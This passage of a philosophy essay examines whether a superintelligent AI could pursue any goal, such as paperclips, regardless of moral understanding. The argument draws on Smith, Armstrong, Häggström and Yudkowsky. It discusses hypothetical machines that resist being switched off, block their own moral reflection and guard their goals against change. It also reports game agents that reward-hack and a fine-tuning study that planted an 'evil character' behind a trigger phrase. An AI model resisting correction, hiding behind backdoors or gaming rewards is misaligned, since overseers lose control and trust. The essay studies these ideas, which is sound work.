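Smith's practicality requirement doesn't rule out the machine either, since it allows for agents who correctly judge what is right but aren't motivated to do it, as long as they are practically irrational. In people, such irrationality includes weakness of will, apathy and despair, which tend to make them worse at most things. The machine's irrationality would be a mismatch between what it wants and what it believes it would want if it were fully rational, and it could still run a thousand factories without a mistake.

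Some philosophers defend a stronger internalism, on which nobody, rational or not, can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being motivated to do it. Dung argues that this view doesn't rule out the machine, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral judgements cause. Strong internalists can accept that a professor of moral philosophy might understand the subject perfectly well in theory and be unmoved by it. They would say that she doesn't mean what she says, or that she lacks the concept of moral obligation and is only using the word as others do.

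Strong internalists would also say that the paperclip maximiser is not making a genuine moral judgement when it tells us that melting down the city is wrong. It still melts down the city, and Dung remarks that this "is not comforting."

If we say that a machine that doesn't care about what is right doesn't know what is right, and so isn't superintelligent, it becomes harder to argue that intelligence brings moral knowledge. Moral knowledge would then include motivation, and we would have to show that an agent can't be highly intelligent without that motivation. If moral knowledge doesn't include motivation, the machine can have it and not care. On Smith's theory the machine does judge sincerely, because to judge an act right is to have a belief about what one would want if one were fully rational, and nothing prevents the machine from having that belief.

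### Could reflection change its goal?

On the weaker reading of the intelligence premise, the paperclip maximiser could exist for a time, but its intelligence would eventually lead it to stop pursuing paperclips. Müller and Cannon make the best case for something like this. They argue that the usual argument for fearing superintelligence uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for intelligence in Bostrom's instrumental sense. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals, and people who reflect on their goals sometimes revise them, including for moral reasons.

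Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about AI think such a system might realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. To have these thoughts, it must be able to look beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They think any line between the thoughts it can have and the thoughts it can't is arbitrary.

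The paperclip maximiser, though, can have all of these thoughts. Müller and Cannon consider whether a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation. They reply that anyone who relies on this possibility has to argue for it, and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The second part of this reply seems mistaken, since the thesis implies that a highly intelligent machine could understand morality and want only paperclips.

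Häggström argues that even if the machine reflected on its goal, it would almost always keep it. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, it would compare them by the standard it already has, which is how many paperclips each goal would lead to. Dung likewise argues that a machine that wants only paperclips has no reason to replace that goal with a moral one, however well it understands morality.

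Bostrom mentions exceptions, including agents that want to become compassionate and agents that change their goals so that others will trust them to keep a bargain. Häggström adds a stranger case, in which a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if the maximiser agrees, and will destroy every paperclip it comes across if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser would agree because that would leave more paperclips in existence.

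One might object that people change their final goals without any such bargain. Dung suggests that our real final goals might be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, or that people and machines differ in this respect. The second answer is easier to defend, because many people seem to care about honesty or their friends for their own sake, and sometimes stop caring.

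Smith would question this reasoning's assumption that an agent acquires a new final goal only if doing so serves the goals it already has. On his account, the finder of the lost wallet needs no earlier desire to make her want to return it. The machine's desires might also change while it reflects, much as new evidence changes people's beliefs whether they like it or not.

Thinking about ethics could change what some machines want. But a superintelligence might foresee this, and it would then have a strong instrumental reason to prevent it. It could stop thinking about ethics, or rewrite itself so that such thoughts no longer affected what it wanted. A person who fears that a book will convert him can choose not to read it, and the machine would be much better at protecting itself in this way. Greater intelligence might therefore make its goal more secure.

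### What a moral realist has to assume

Häggström agrees that the Go-playing machine could consider whether killing all humans is bad. But he adds that intelligence also helps an agent avoid false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it may be false that killing everyone is bad.

A moral realist would say that this is not what "bad" means. Häggström accepts that most of his defence fails if the realism, moral knowledge and internalism in his 2018 argument all hold, and the internalism is strong enough to compel the machine to act morally. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also admits to "a bit of circularity" in his claim that a machine which gave up paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its final goal. The claim assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable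 final goal of that kind, which his opponents deny.

If we grant convergence, Smith's theory might supply the objective morality and a way to learn it, but not the compulsion to act on it. As Dung points out, an internalism that applies only to practically rational agents might not apply to a superintelligence.

We would try to stop the machine from melting down our cities, so it would have to predict what we would do, and for that it would have to understand the moral beliefs we act on. Even if moral understanding is motivating, the machine could do this without coming to care about us, because it would need to know only what we think is right. An anthropologist can likewise predict what the followers of a religion will do on a holy day without sharing their faith.

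Dung also discusses a more empirical argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who draws partly on evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove a machine's moral responses without damaging its intelligence. Dung replies that this concerns the machine's ability to reason about morality, not what it wants. This reply may be too quick, since responding properly to someone's pain would normally include caring about it. But as Dung reads him, Railton claims only that a superintelligence would tend to be moral, not that it would have to be. Dung thinks that refuting the orthogonality thesis would require showing that certain abilities require certain final goals.

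In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) writes that if moral truths are objective and AI systems are agents, these systems will depart from human values only where those values are mistaken. She also insists that recognising an obligation does not compel anyone to fulfil it, so her conclusion follows only if the AI is a moral agent that chooses to do what it recognises as right. Her argument therefore gives us no reason to think that the paperclip maximiser would change.

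Sekatskaya also imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make us stop caring about babies. We would refuse to take it, even for a reward, because we care about babies now. She argues that an AI that really cared about people might likewise choose to keep that concern, even if it could delete it. This seems right, but her argument relies on the same kind of stability of goals that Bostrom and Dung describe. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have a similar reason to refuse a pill that made it care about babies.

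## Can a highly intelligent system be built with any goal?

The argument built on Smith's theory implies that nobody could build a superintelligence that went on pursuing an immoral goal. Suppose a very capable engineer tries to build one. She wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't mind who dies for them. She has read *The Moral Problem*, so she expects her machine to be pushed towards morality as its intelligence grows, and she does all she can to prevent this. If she could succeed, the argument's conclusion would be false, and so would at least one of its premises, even if we couldn't say which.

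### Armstrong's narrower thesis

Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, relies on cases like this one in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals." He extends Bostrom's exception for machines that want to be stupid to all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, for example because it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. Neither exclusion helps a defender of the argument from Smith, because a desire for paperclips is simple and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

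Like Bostrom, Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, which he also calls efficiency. His thesis is only that such agents could exist, not that they would keep their goals. The thesis alone therefore does not bear on the weaker reading of the intelligence premise, though his argument about designers does.

Armstrong sets aside the dispute over moral realism. Philosophers disagree about both what moral realism means and whether it is true, and no experiment can currently settle the matter. He wants to know which motives people could program into a machine, and he hopes that studying machines will also show which kinds of agent moral arguments can affect. Nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to refuse to detonate because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different. This seems a fair way to proceed, because if the engineer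 can build her machine, any moral facts that exist did not prevent her from building it.

### From ideal agents to real ones

Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. Its inventor, Hutter, explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that in each cycle AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward. To choose an action, it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, treating each as a hypothesis about the world. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a program ten bits longer than another counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI then chooses the action that leads to the highest total reward over the rest of its life, averaged over all these programs by weight.

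This procedure does not depend on what the reward is for. We could reward AIXI for winning at chess, rescuing children or making paperclips, and it would plan equally well. Nobody could run AIXI itself, because the calculation never finishes, but Hutter reports that one scaled-down version learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without anyone telling it the rules.

AIXI is not quite the example Armstrong needs. In *General purpose intelligence*, a draft he posted online in 2012, he wrote that AIXI would work with any utility function. A reader objected that it can maximise only a signal it receives, and in the published paper he refers to reward signals instead. If we rewarded AIXI for making paperclips, it would try to maximise the reward, and might do so by threatening whoever hands it out. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and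 Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function, but the function still ranks histories of the agent's actions and perceptions, not states of the world.

Armstrong also calls AIXI the best possible agent of its kind, which is too strong. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter 2015) shows that AIXI's performance depends on the programming language in which it writes its hypotheses. If the language is badly chosen, AIXI predicts that departing from some fixed routine will bring no further reward, so it sticks to the routine unless the routine yields almost none. But this is a fault in its starting beliefs, and it could affect an agent with any goal. Neither problem helps Smith's side much, since an agent devoted to a reward signal is no closer to morality than one devoted to paperclips.

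Armstrong moves from AIXI to machines that could exist by imagining an agent with unlimited resources that has to design a limited machine to pursue the agent's goal in our world. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the agent itself isn't. Someone who thinks that no efficient machine could have a certain goal must therefore say that this agent would fail, that a human society with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years would also fail, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce the machine. Armstrong adds that a society is itself a kind of algorithm, so they must even deny that a rich and highly motivated society could achieve the goal. He thinks this denial contradicts everything we know about human nature, and the history of well-organised conquest suggests that he is right.

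Armstrong acknowledges that these are not separate arguments, because the other failures all follow from the claim that the machine is impossible. A convinced rationalist could reply that even an unlimited designer can't make a round square, but she would need a good reason to think the machine is impossible in the same way. Armstrong wrote in his draft that the paper would succeed if it forced his opponents to offer positive arguments instead of treating their view as the default. Smith's theory offers such an argument, but it would have to be very well supported to outweigh everything on Armstrong's list, and Smith has withdrawn the part about convergence.

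### A designer who expects convergence

A designer with an immoral goal has as much reason as her machine to keep the machine's goal from changing, and she would use every method she knew to prevent it. The convergence that Armstrong argues against would have to happen despite the efforts of all such designers, including those who expected it. He also asks why a failed attempt to build in an immoral goal should produce a moral one. A failed attempt to build a paperclip maximiser might produce a machine that makes staples instead. He finds it more plausible that some kinds of goal cannot be built into a machine than that nearly all attempts lead to the same few goals.

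The engineer could also assemble her machine from parts. An oracle, in Armstrong's sense, is a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. She could connect one to a machine of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. That machine would ask the oracle what would happen if it took various actions, then take whichever led to the most paperclips. Together they would be a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who thinks this is impossible has to say that nobody can build an oracle. That is hard to believe, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions. If oracles were impossible, only machines with the right goals could have this ability, and they would lose it if their goals changed.

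An oracle need not be an agent. A weather model, for example, predicts the weather without wanting anything. A defender of Smith therefore can't assume that the oracle would be fully rational, see what its answers were for, and refuse to give them. The intelligence premise is about agents, so it doesn't apply to an oracle of this kind, but it does apply to the combined system, which wants paperclips.

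Armstrong thinks convergence sounds plausible mainly because of how people word it. Many people would accept that all rational beings designed by humans would share a morality, but it sounds ridiculous to say that "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task". Replacing "rational" with "efficient" is a good test of the intelligence premise, because someone who accepts that premise without argument may be moving from "efficient" to "rational" without noticing. It is a poor test of the convergence premise because it changes the claim, since Smith's fully rational agents have reflected on what to want as well as on how to get it.

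One reader of the draft suggested that efficiency and morality might be connected. A machine may need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that ability may lead every agent that has it to the same goal, because philosophers dislike arbitrariness and might come to see every other goal as arbitrary. This is close to Smith's complaint about arbitrary reasons. Armstrong replied that he wanted to show only that this was very unlikely, not that it was impossible. Another commenter gave a better answer. Avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps an agent achieve any goal, so a machine could need to do this to become superintelligent. But avoiding arbitrary goals doesn't help a machine achieve the goal it already has, so it could become superintelligent and still keep an arbitrary one.

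### Minds that no argument would move

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, makes a more general claim in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He thinks that whether an argument compels assent depends on the mind that processes it, and that for every argument, however convincing, some possible mind rejects it. A trillion bits can specify any of two to the power of a trillion minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. He also imagines a mind in which a transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. A nearly identical mind could contain a little grey man who climbs out at that moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts, so that this mind doesn't accept the argument.

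This argument begs the question when used against the convergence premise. Smith claims only that reasoning would move every fully rational mind, not every possible mind. Yudkowsky's claim applies to arithmetic as much as to ethics, and when a mind rejects a valid proof, we conclude that something is wrong with the mind. Smith can say the same about the mind with the grey man in it, so an objection that treats that mind as fully rational assumes what he denies.

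The claim weakens the intelligence premise more, provided that a mind unmoved by moral arguments can also be highly intelligent. Yudkowsky contrasts ignoring moral arguments with misjudging evidence. After drawing four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, one mind puts the chance of drawing another red at 5/7, while a mind with odder starting assumptions puts it at 2/7. If most of the balls are red, the second mind will lose its bets, and a mind that made such mistakes about everything could hardly outwit us. Ignoring moral arguments doesn't handicap a paperclip-making mind in this way, since it makes at least as many paperclips as it would if it heeded them.

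A rationalist who accepts that the engineer's machine could exist can call it a defective agent. This would be the natural answer for Smith, who already counts sharks as low-ranking agents. The rationalist can then keep the convergence premise and go on criticising the machine's desires. But she has to give up the intelligence premise, because the machine is superintelligent without being fully rational, so she no longer has an objection to Bostrom.

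Alternatively, she can deny that the machine is an agent. Bostrom's thesis is about possible agents, so the machine would then not be an example of it. But the machine forms accurate beliefs and acts on them to get what it wants, which is all that Smith requires for a shark to count as an agent. If she excludes the machine only because it wants the wrong things, she has redefined "agent", and Armstrong could restate his thesis as one about efficient algorithms.

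### Evidence from trained systems

Armstrong concedes that he has not "proved" his thesis for systems that we could build, though he thinks he has made it more likely. *orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a practical reason for caution. A system that can accept any goal has to search for a plan each time, whereas a system trained for one purpose can learn shortcuts and ignore whatever doesn't affect its reward. Building a machine that could accept any goal would therefore require more resources, but the engineer needs a machine with only one goal and could train it to make paperclips from the start.

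Dung argues that current methods already separate goals from abilities. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns more of it. They can train a system to be excellent at earning almost any reward, as long as the rewards aren't too rare. Some game-playing programs have found ways to collect points without playing the game as intended, for instance by moving in circles endlessly. Dung leaves open whether every reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need, and whether his argument extends to other kinds of training. A system rewarded for moving in circles would probably never learn much physics, but one rewarded for making paperclips might, because making enormous numbers of them requires it.

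Experiments on language models provide less direct evidence, since they measure how models answer questions, not their ultimate goals. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) further trained two models, with about 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance, answered in the voice of an evil character. For comparison, they also trained models on answers that were merely wrong. Another model then graded replies to new questions, counting a reply as misaligned only if it showed a clear intention to harm or control people or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. The models trained on evil answers scored much higher for misalignment than those trained on wrong answers, which scored close to zero. The evil training barely changed scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge,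 while the wrong-answer training lowered them. The researchers could also switch the character on and off in a single model by training it on 500 evil answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 harmless ones without it.

Changing a model's values sometimes lowers its performance. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) reports tests on three models trained towards each of ten basic human values. Their average MMLU scores fell from 65.7 to 63.0 per cent, from 49.2 to 47.2 and from 72.6 to 70.2. These losses are too small to suggest that a model's abilities depend on having particular values.

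Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that earlier studies often failed to distinguish bad behaviour from lost ability. They trained eight models on thirteen harmful datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the extra training alone did not cause the increase in the other models.

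In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen objects to separating intelligence from values because no agent could finish examining every possible course of action. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are more sequences than particles in the universe. Values solve this problem by filtering out what doesn't matter, and language models learn them from human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Heylighen thinks that forcing the model to pursue a single goal would remove these filters and make it less intelligent.

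An intelligent system must be able to ignore most possibilities, as he says, but what is relevant depends on its goal. A chess program can ignore most lines of play without caring about people. Developers can also override the values a model has absorbed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models, some of which behaved much better than others because of their early training. Further training on any of three harmful datasets, such as bad medical advice, made all four misbehave, and the better early training gave no meaningful protection.

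This evidence about what people can build does not settle Smith's claim about what full rationality requires. Training changes a model without giving it any reason to change, so a model with an evil character has not reflected on its desires and found them justified, and Smith could call it irrational. If every language model turned out to have decent values, that would not support him either, because the models all learn from much the same human writing, which would be enough to explain their agreement.
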